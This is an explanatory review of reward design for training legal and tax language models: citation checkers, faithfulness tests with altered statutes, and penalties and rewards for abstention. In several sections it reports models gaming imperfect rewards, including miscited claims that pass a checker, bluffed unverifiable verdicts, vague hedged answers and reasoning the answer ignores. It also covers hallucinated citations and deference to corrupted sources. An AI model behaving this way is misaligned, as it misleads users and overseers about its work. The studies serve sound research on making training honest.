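Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while the other measure fell on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended very low, a version trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning added little. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

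None of these tasks involved law or retrieved documents, and multi-step tax questions may depend more on written reasoning than some of the puzzles did. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rewards based on the final answer. Adding a grounding reward does not remove the problem, because it can make the written reasoning agree better with the source without making the answer depend on that reasoning. Yu and colleagues found two remedies that might also work for law and tax. One was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. The other was adding their two measures to the reward, which kept accuracy about the same and made the answers depend more on the reasoning.

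### Changing the provision

A more direct test is to change the law in the prompt and ask the question again. Wallat and colleagues write that a citation is faithful only if changing the relevant information in the cited document would make the model either change its answer or reach it in a different way. They did not test this condition.

Suppose a single homeowner with a $400,000 gain asks how much is exempt, and the model is prompted to answer from the supplied texts.

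| What the prompt contains | Answer from the text | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The real section 121(b) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Section 121(b) with the limit changed to $310,000 | $310,000 | $250,000 |
| Everything except section 121(b) | The texts do not give the limit | $250,000 |
| The real section 121(b) and a change to an irrelevant section | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Ordinary tests use only the first row, where both kinds of model give the same answer. The second and third rows separate them. The last row is a control for models that change their answer after any alteration. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses similar pairs, but alters the facts of Chinese cases rather than the statutes. It then checks whether the model's choice of statute changes when it should. It also adds misleading text from the user that should not change the choice.

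Passing shows that a model can follow a text that contradicts its memory. The model may still answer from memory when the two agree, so the test can't prove where any one answer came from. A failure can also mean different things. A model that answers $250,000 and warns that the supplied section looks wrong has noticed the text and is giving its user good advice. If it instead cites the altered section as support for $250,000, it has attached the citation without using it.

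#### When following the text is the mistake

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, count it as a failure when a model follows an altered text. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They altered the supplied documents in four ways: changing dates, changing the scope of a rule, changing which provision overrides another, and adding distracting information. The alterations pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it, and the prompt allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

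Models tended to rely on the altered texts even when these conflicted with what they had learned in training. Larger models were more prone to this, and Molfetta and colleagues link the tendency to larger models being better at following instructions. In the same study, medical models benefited more reliably from good sources.

The same behaviour is therefore a success in the section 121 test and a failure here, because the users need different things. Someone who supplies the current statute wants the model to follow it over an outdated memory, while someone whose search has returned a corrupted or superseded text wants the model to notice. A grounding reward of the EvidenceRL type suits only the first situation. It rewards the model for agreeing with the supplied text whether or not that text is right, so it could well make a model more deferential to a bad source.

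#### Using real amendments

Using real amendments avoids the problem of fake law, because both versions are genuine and the date of the case determines which one applies. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the sections that Thai courts had relied on, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once as they stand today. In one 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim because the 1999 text did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. One model correctly answered no given the 1999 text and yes given the later one.

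That model's answer clearly depended on the text. Across the whole benchmark, the effect on outcomes was much smaller:

| Cited law | Agreed with the court: current text | Agreed with the court: text in force at the time | Gain in overall mark (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the decision | 60.9% | 61.2% | 0.01 |
| Amended since | 57.6% | 59.2% | 0.25 |
| Repealed since | 53.9% | 58.4% | 0.79 |

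The bottom row is close to a test of removing the provision, because a repealed section has no current text to give the models. Without the governing provision, the models still often reached the court's verdict, and agreement fell by only 4.5 percentage points. Their reasoning suffered more, with the average mark falling from 4.83 to 3.88 among the answers that agreed with the court.

Part of the explanation is that many verdicts are a choice between two outcomes, so a model can often agree with the court by luck or from a general sense of who deserved to win. The percentages are also totals, so they would stay the same if the wrong text turned ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right. A better measure would be how often each model changed its verdict on the same question when the rule changed.

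Switching versions made no difference to the average mark on the 331 questions where an amendment had changed only the wording. All of the loss on amended sections came from the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule itself. This is what one would expect if the models were using the meaning of the provisions, at least when writing their explanations.

Stronger models depend less on having the text. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory, while the five best models scored between 7.58 and 8.04 with the court's sections in the prompt. Muse Glimmer 30B, a much smaller model, scored 3.34 from memory and 5.75 with the sections. A leading model could probably produce a correct answer and citation without the provision, so getting both right is weak evidence that it used the provision.

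Older systems also have trouble with changes in the law. *LawShift*, published in 2025, tested how five models that predict case outcomes respond to 31 types of statutory change and found significant limitations.

#### Putting the test into the reward

A developer could use altered sources in training as well as in testing. *Evidence-RL* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from EvidenceRL, does something similar for questions about images. For each answer the model produces in training, the method neutralises the part of the image that should support the answer and checks whether the answer depends on it.

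The tax equivalent would be fairly easy to build for rules that contain a number. The program could change the limit in section 121(b), recalculate the right answer, and reward the model only if it got both versions right. This would roughly double the compute needed to generate answers. It would also train the model to accept whatever limit it finds in its prompt, which is the weakness Molfetta and colleagues describe.

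Using genuine old versions of the law would reduce that risk. For example, Parliament has cut the UK's annual capital gains exemption twice since 2022–23. A developer could supply all three dated versions, ask the same question for each year, and reward the model for using the version that applied. A large model might remember all three figures, so the developer would still need some invented amounts to test whether it was using the text.

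No one appears to have published an altered-source or removed-source test of a legal model trained with a grounding reward. Tamo and colleagues ran neither test on their bar exam models. Molfetta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, but not the version that Tamo and colleagues trained. Giving both versions the same altered EU texts would be an easy way to test whether the grounding reward taught the model to use the law or only to match whatever text it is given.

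## How reliable the checkers are

A checker's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single review. When a lawyer runs a finished brief through a citation checker, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed error leaves the brief no worse than before. In training, the same checker scores thousands of answers, and the model becomes more likely to write whatever passed, including errors the checker missed.

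The loss is easy to calculate if each claim earns 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails. The average reward for supported claims is then the rate at which they pass, and the same goes for unsupported ones:

reward gap = pass rate of supported claims − pass rate of unsupported claims

A perfect checker has a gap of 1 between its pass rates for supported and unsupported claims. A checker that passes 80% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones has a gap of 0.5, so it gives half the signal the developer intended. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't restore the lost signal. In a large group of one-claim answers, half of them supported, the mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Supported answers then get an average advantage of 0.50, compared with 1 under a perfect checker.

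If a checker's errors are random, they mostly average out, and the model still learns the right behavior, but more slowly. If the errors halve the signal and the noise stays the same, detecting the signal takes about four times as many answers.

Consistent errors are worse. Suppose 30% of the unsupported claims cite a source that is on the right topic but doesn't support them, and the checker passes all of these and no other unsupported claims. These miscited claims earn a reward of 1, while supported claims average only 0.8. Training therefore favours miscited claims over supported ones, even though unsupported claims as a whole still average 0.5 less than supported claims. As the model writes more miscited claims, that gap shrinks, and it reaches zero when they make up 80% of the unsupported claims. A developer who measured the checker only once, before training, would miss this.

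### Right topic, wrong page

Published tests of checkers usually report recall (the share of bad citations flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of good citations flagged). The reward gap is recall minus the false positive rate.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested fourteen model configurations as judges of legal citations. Each model received a passage with one citation marked and the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the source supported the claim, answering yes or no, and explain why. About 2,000 of the citations came from American court opinions and about 750 from briefs.

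Verma treated the original citations as good and made bad ones in three ways. The easy version replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document. The medium version, used only for court opinions, replaced it with another case cited nearby. The hard version kept the case and changed only the page number, so the model saw a page from the right case, but usually one that dealt with a different point.

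These are some of the results for court opinions. The last two columns give the reward gap on wrong pages, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a stricter one.

| Model | Unrelated case flagged | Wrong page flagged | Good citations flagged | Gap | Gap, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
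| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Every model caught nearly all the unrelated cases. On wrong pages, recall ranged from 37% to 61% across the fourteen configurations. The best gap with the ordinary prompt was 0.47, slightly worse than in the 80% and 30% example. The model with the highest recall would not necessarily make the best reward. GPT-4o flagged the most wrong pages and Claude Opus 4.6 the fewest, but GPT-4o has the smaller gap because it also flagged a third of the good citations. The gaps are approximate because the false positive rate covers all good citations, including those without a page number.

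Models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of wrong pages. Verma suggests briefs may make narrower claims, so a wrong page contradicts them more obviously, but did not test this explanation.

The missed errors fit the pattern of consistent error described above. Pages of the same decision share parties, a dispute and vocabulary, and models often treated that overlap as support. One passage cited a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, attributed a sentence to page 371 that isn't there. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 explanations that Verma examined for missed errors claimed that the page expressly or explicitly stated something it did not, so a lawyer who read only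 the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

A simple text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the hard examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page.

The stricter prompt told models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that merely covered the same topic. It raised recall on wrong pages for every model, but it also increased the number of good citations flagged. Verma concludes that it made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. The stricter prompt would still usually make a better reward, because the gap between wrong pages caught and good citations flagged widened for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions and 11 of the 14 on briefs.

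The labels are imperfect too. Three legal analysts checked a small sample, and their verdicts matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Courts repeat themselves, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim. If so, the true recall is somewhat higher.

Verma left out statutes and regulations, so the test gives little direct evidence about tax. The tax equivalent of a wrong page is a wrong subsection, such as citing section 121(a) for the $250,000 limit in section 121(b). Both subsections concern the sale of a home, so a judge that relies on topic could easily accept either. A developer could build a test for this error with little effort by swapping subsections within the same section.

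### Checkers that search for the source

Verma's models were given the relevant text, but in practice a checker often has to find it first. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT to draft them, and gave half of these errors of the five kinds in their taxonomy. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by language models in an earlier study and checked by hand.

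Five models ran as agents, each able to search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and keep a running record of what it had verified. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used its own search process. Precision here is the share of flagged passages that contained an error.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
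| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without search | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Claude Code had the highest F1, but it missed more than a third of the errors. The GPT-5 agent missed fewer than a sixth, though about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Search raised recall for all five models, but it lowered the F1 of the two weakest because they flagged many more good citations. These figures can't be converted into a reward gap because precision depends on how common the errors are, and Liu and colleagues made them unusually common.

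The agents' recall varied widely between kinds of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Name and number do not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 18.9% |

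Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect, but four of the five models had their lowest recall on wrong pages. Missing page numbers in free databases can explain only part of this, since Verma's models were given the cited page and still missed many of the mismatches. Better data would help an agent find the page, but the agent would still have to judge what the page supports.

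Agents are also slow and sometimes unreliable. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt contained only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Running out of steps explained 36.7% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analysed, and another 30.6% came from faults such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format.

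At that rate, checking a group of 64 short answers, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would take about 980 steps per training question. This would be expensive, and the traffic might exceed what free databases allow. Agents are more practical for auditing a sample of answers. In the benchmark, they found more than ten errors human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

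#### Why rarer errors are harder to penalise

The weaknesses of existence checks would matter less if models stopped inventing citations. Liu and colleagues tested whether they had by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users in its day. They modelled the prompts on real filings that contained hallucinated citations, and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw.

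The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. These are minimum figures, because they count only citations that don't exist or whose name and number belong to different cases. They also stop at GPT-5.1, so they don't cover the models released in 2026.

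Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. Other courts had cited the median case in GPT-3.5's documents over 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder to verify, but they don't explain the later rise in hallucination, since the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest hallucination rate.

A lower rate changes what a checker's penalties teach. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. For every 1,000 citations, it would hand out these penalties:

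| Share of citations that are false | False citations penalised | Genuine citations penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 225 | 38 |
| 6.57% | 59 | 47 |
| 1.23% | 11 | 49 |

At the lowest rate, about four in five penalties fall on genuine citations. The reward gap is 0.85 in every row, so a genuine citation still scores better on average than a fabricated one. But if the 5% is mostly real cases missing from the database, false positives that did little harm early in training can become the main problem as the model improves.

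### Reward models trained for law

A developer can also train a reward model on ranked pairs of answers, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT, and use it to score new answers without an expert's list. Three projects from 2026 built or tested such models for law. They differ in who or what decided which answer was better.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four open models either the passage that answered the question, mixed with nine others, or ten passages that did not contain the answer. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the 2,400 responses. When the answering passage was missing, declining to answer ranked above answering. When it was present, answering ranked above declining, and answers were then compared on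 how well the passages supported them, whether they were correct and whether they were complete. This produced 1,220 pairs.

The models tested had between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, and several were trained on the pairs. Ministral-8B picked the better answer 59.3% of the time before training and 84.9% after the training that worked best, which also used pairs from outside law. If the answer the model picks earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the gap between the average rewards of the better and worse answers is twice the accuracy minus 1. That gap rose from 0.19 to 0.70.

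Most of the improvement appeared only after Franzone and colleagues evened out the lengths of the answers. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100. The training method compares the total probability of each answer, which every extra token lowers, so length can outweigh quality. Training on the original legal pairs alone brought Ministral-8B to 61.9% accuracy. After they rewrote refusals and bad answers to match the length of good ones, training on legal pairs alone brought it to 81.8%. They apparently rewrote the evaluation pairs as well, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten style.

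The 84.9% also mainly measures how well the model chooses when to answer. Of the 280 pairs used for evaluation, 242 depended on that choice, and only 24 on how well the passages supported the answer. Other language models reproduced 91.7% of the preferences, but no lawyer checked them. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether training a model against these scores would improve its answers.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) involved people more directly. It has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote marking criteria, software or a language model scored the answers, and an annotator then checked each pair. The benchmark includes only pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, agreement was about 80%, so differences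 of a point or two between judges' scores mean little.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.74. General models mostly beat specialised reward models. Huang and colleagues also trained their own reward models on about 39,000 legal pairs scored by GPT-5.2. They started from Qwen3-8B, which scored 75.7% with a prompt alone. One training method raised accuracy to 79.0% and another lowered it to 73.0%. Showing the untrained model a reference answer raised accuracy more than either method, to 82.3%.

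Judges generally scored higher when given a reference answer, which is useful for training because the developer often has one. Qwen3-14B scored 86.1% with a reference answer, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.7 without one, so a cheap judge with the answer can replace an expensive judge without it. In document drafting, however, a reference answer made some judges worse.

Huang and colleagues also had ten judges choose the best of four answers written by Qwen3-4B. The judges ranked in almost the same order on this task as on the benchmark, and the best choices raised the average score on two other legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3. This is encouraging, but during training a model could adapt to a judge's blind spots, which it can't do when the judge only chooses among four answers.

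Of the three, only Cai, Dai and colleagues (*LEXREWARD*, 2026) trained a model against the reward. With help from legal experts, they divided the quality of a Chinese legal answer into style, content (the people, facts, statutes and decision) and reasoning. Fixed rules scored style, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored content without seeing a reference answer. Reasoning was scored by either the rules or DeepSeek, depending on the task. They used these scores to create training pairs for LexRM, a family of reward models built on Qwen3-8B. The content model was trained on only 2,244 pairs.

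They then used GRPO to train another copy of Qwen3-8B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They compared LexRM with a simpler reward that scored the final answer or, for style, overlap with a reference text.

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | GRPO with simpler reward | GRPO with LexRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Content, average of five tests | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
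| Statute prediction, one of the five | 75.45 | 80.45 | 78.64 |
| Reasoning, overall | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |
| Statutes, one part of reasoning | 39.40 | 37.90 | 39.55 |

The content tests compare the answers with known results, so the model could not raise these scores just by writing answers that the reward judge rates highly. The six-point gain is therefore better evidence than EvidenceRL's bar exam results, for which the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final scores.

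Most of the gain came from predicting prison sentences, calculating sums of money and naming the right charge, so it is weaker evidence of better citations. The simpler reward did better on statute prediction. In the reasoning test, LexRM barely changed the statute score, which stayed below the 42.10 that Qwen3-8B had before any training. So a learned legal reward can make a model better at legal tasks, but Cai and colleagues give little reason to prefer it to an expert's list when the aim is to cite the right statute.

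### Choosing and combining checkers

The four kinds of checker differ in cost and in the errors they miss:

| Checker | Cost | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | One query per citation | Existence, matching names, exact quotations | Real authorities that do not support the claim |
| Entailment classifier | One run of a small model per claim and source | Whether a short passage supports a short claim | Arguments by analogy and rules applied to facts |
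| Language-model judge | One call to a larger model, with the source in the prompt | Support, reasoning and completeness | The wrong passage on the right topic |
| Agent with search | About 15 steps per excerpt | All of these, including finding the source | Sources absent from its databases, and citations left when its steps run out |

None of the checkers reliably detects a change in the law unless its sources record that change, and CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law.

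Combining checkers helps if they make different mistakes. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 87% of good citations and 40% of those with a wrong page. Suppose a second check passes 95% of the good citations and half of the bad ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's. Requiring citations to pass both checks would let through about 83% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so the reward gap would rise from 0.47 to about 0.62. An exact search for quoted words is a good candidate for the second check because its result doesn't depend on the page's topic. A second language model would probably help less, since it is likely to make mistakes on the same pages.

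The cheapest sensible arrangement is to run lookups and quotation searches on every answer, then send only those that pass to a judge that has the cited text and, if possible, a reference answer. The developer could reserve agents and lawyers for auditing samples of the model's latest answers. Repeating those audits during training matters more than the checker's exact benchmark score, because the errors in a benchmark stay fixed while the model's errors shift toward those the checker misses.

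## Penalising unsupported claims and rewarding abstention

A model can also avoid a hallucination by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by saying that the available sources do not settle the question. Whether training encourages abstention depends on how the reward scores it compared with a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

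"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares the model to a student in an exam. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a blank earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Citation F1 has the same flaw, because an answer that cites only a wrong section scores 0, the same as an answer that cites nothing.

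Reward models trained on human ratings may not help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this bias. Models are also most likely to get rare facts wrong, and law is full of them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Rarely cited trial court decisions pose much the same problem, and *PhantomBench* (2026) names law among the fields where rare terms and users without expertise make fabrication a particular concern. Retrieval supplies some of the missing facts, but when the search fails, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

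### The abstention threshold

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − c × (1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above 0 only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% likely to be right about a tax limit would lose 0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would gain 0.2 on average.

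Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt so the model can adapt to them. Their proposal is for scoring benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward.

Standard GRPO can distort the confidence threshold set by the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 3, and seven of the eight answers in a group abstain while one attempts the question. The attempt's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. An attempt that is right 60% of the time therefore has a positive average advantage, so training encourages it despite its expected score of −0.6. The penalty keeps its relative size in groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. A developer who wants a threshold other than 50% should consider subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

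### Penalties for each claim

When a long legal answer gets a single right-or-wrong score, one false claim counts the same as ten. Suppose each claim is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, and one false claim makes the whole answer wrong. Five claims have a 77% chance of all being right, and six have a 74% chance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, the model would do better to abstain than to make six claims, and its expected score would be highest if it made just one.

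Scoring each claim separately removes that problem but can create another. Suppose a single homeowner asks how much of the gain from selling her home is exempt under section 121, and an expert lists five points that a full answer should cover: the $250,000 limit, the ownership and residence test, the restriction to one exempt sale every two years, the reduced limit for some early sales, and the treatment of past depreciation. The table shows four answers, each scored in four ways.

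| Answer | Minus 1 per unsupported claim | Share of claims supported | Points covered, minus 1 per unsupported claim | Points covered, minus 3 per unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of the gain may be exempt" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Up to $250,000 is exempt" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four points covered, one unsupported claim | −1 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| All five points covered | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

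Under the first two scores, the vague answer does as well as the complete one. Every extra claim adds risk without adding reward, so a model would learn to write little. It would also learn to hedge with "may", since a statute that exempts some gains supports the claim that a gain may be exempt. Rewarding each point covered fixes this. But with a penalty of 3, an answer with four sound points and one unsupported claim scores no higher than the one-line answer, so the size of the penalty still affects how much the model writes.

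Rewarding coverage requires an expert's list of what to cover. A warning that is not on the list earns nothing even if it is correct and useful, and it loses points if it is wrong. Giving no reward for substance is worse. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, a model rewarded for legal style mostly stopped giving verdicts.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of the three-way score, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two small open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of general factual questions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Where the paper does not report an abstention rate, the figure is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

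| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| GRPO, abstaining scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| GRPO, three-way score | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

Scoring abstentions as wrong produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. By comparison, the three-way score reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. This is a better result unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than a fifth of the benefit from a right one.

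The difference comes from groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The three-way score ranks the abstentions higher in these groups, while scoring both as wrong gives them the same reward, so the model learns nothing. Wei and colleagues also sampled 256 answers to each question before training and labelled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Rewarding abstention on those questions did not improve the three-way score, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

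The gain in right answers did not appear in every setting. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, wrong answers fell by at least 32 points for both models, with and without retrieval, but right answers rose only for Llama with retrieval. In the other three cases, right answers fell by 1 to 4 points.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has a higher expected reward only when p exceeds (a + 1) ÷ 2, which gives the thresholds below. The last two columns show the resulting models' scores with a penalty of 1 and of 3 for each wrong answer.

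| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that giving no reward for abstention works best and that a positive reward makes the model abstain too often. That is true when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm is three times the benefit, which is plausible in law, the model they considered too cautious performs better.

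### Refusing when the documents lack the answer

A legal research tool often has to judge whether the documents it has found contain the answer, regardless of what the model remembers. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) trains models to make that judgement with a two-stage method called Ground-GRPO. In the first stage, the model sees 300 questions that the supplied documents answer, and earns 0.5 for a correct statement and another 0.5 for citing it properly. A correct statement with a bad citation loses 0.5. In the second stage, the model sees 3,000 questions, half of which the documents don't answer. It earns 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one.

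Sim and colleagues report how often each model answered and a combined score for its decisions to answer or refuse. Together these determine the underlying counts, which for the standard version of Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, are:

| Test | Answerable questions it answered | Unanswerable questions it refused |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 502 of 610 (82%) | 169 of 338 (50%) |
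| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 255 of 295 (86%) | 435 of 705 (62%) |
| ELI5 (questions needing an explanation) | 132 of 207 (64%) | 583 of 793 (74%) |

This is a real improvement, since the model answered nearly everything before training, but it is still far from what a lawyer would want. The model attempted half of the ASQA questions that its documents could not answer. The middle column also counts all attempts, including wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples derived from GPT-4 made Qwen3-8B refuse more often on QAMPARI. It refused 601 of the 705 unanswerable questions but answered only 191 of the 295 answerable ones.

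The same reward had very different effects on other models. The standard version of Llama-3.1-8B went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them. Versions that wrote out their reasoning first usually balanced answering and abstaining better. Two-stage training worked better than the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and test.

The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. Without it, Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, the score of a model that answers all 1,000 questions. The reward values may partly explain this. Suppose the model expects that, if the documents contain the right answer, it will state that answer with a bad citation. With the penalty, it would get a reward of 0.5 for doing so, so answering beats refusing only if the chance that the documents contain the answer is above 67%. Without the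 penalty, the reward would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 50%.

Some refusals came after the model had already reached an answer in its reasoning. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model identified Josef Bican, with 805, in its reasoning but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer raised that agreement by 8% on average but slightly lowered the overall score. If a legal product hid the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal and couldn't tell that the model had found the authority.

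TruthRL and Ground-GRPO both used general questions, mostly with short factual answers, so their results provide little evidence about questions where the law is in the documents but its application is uncertain. Franzone and colleagues did not train a model with their legal abstention scores.

### Paying for claims that nobody can check

An abstention is itself a claim that may be hard to check. A program can look up a case that a model cites, but it can't easily confirm that no court has decided a point. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when one verdict earns a reward only with proof and the other earns it without being checked.

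Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts, rules and a proposed conclusion, and must decide whether the conclusion follows. If it answers that the conclusion does not follow, it must list everything that does. A program checks the list, and a valid one earns r. If the model answers that the conclusion follows but gives no valid proof, it still earns b, so it can always earn b by bluffing on problems where the conclusion does not follow.

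If the model produces a valid list with probability p, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that the model will stay honest during training if p × r is greater than b. Their model started with p = 0.77, and b was 0.6, so r had to be above about 0.78. With r = 0.831, the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 94% of these problems after 100 training steps. With r = 0.621, it had stopped giving that verdict by step 60.

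Just below the threshold, whether models ended up honest depended on the check. At r = 0.737 the ratio is 0.95, so bluffing earns slightly more reward at first. Bottman and Oblomkov trained four models with the check and four with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid. Both gave the same average reward at the start. All four models trained with the check became less honest at first and then recovered, ending at 68% to 85% honesty. All four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less.

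The model got better at writing valid lists because the check rewarded only those. Its success rate rose to between 0.86 and 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. The lottery rewarded bad lists as often as good ones, so it gave the model no incentive to improve. A citation checker that passed sound and unsound authorities at the same rate would have the same flaw, even if its average score looked reasonable.

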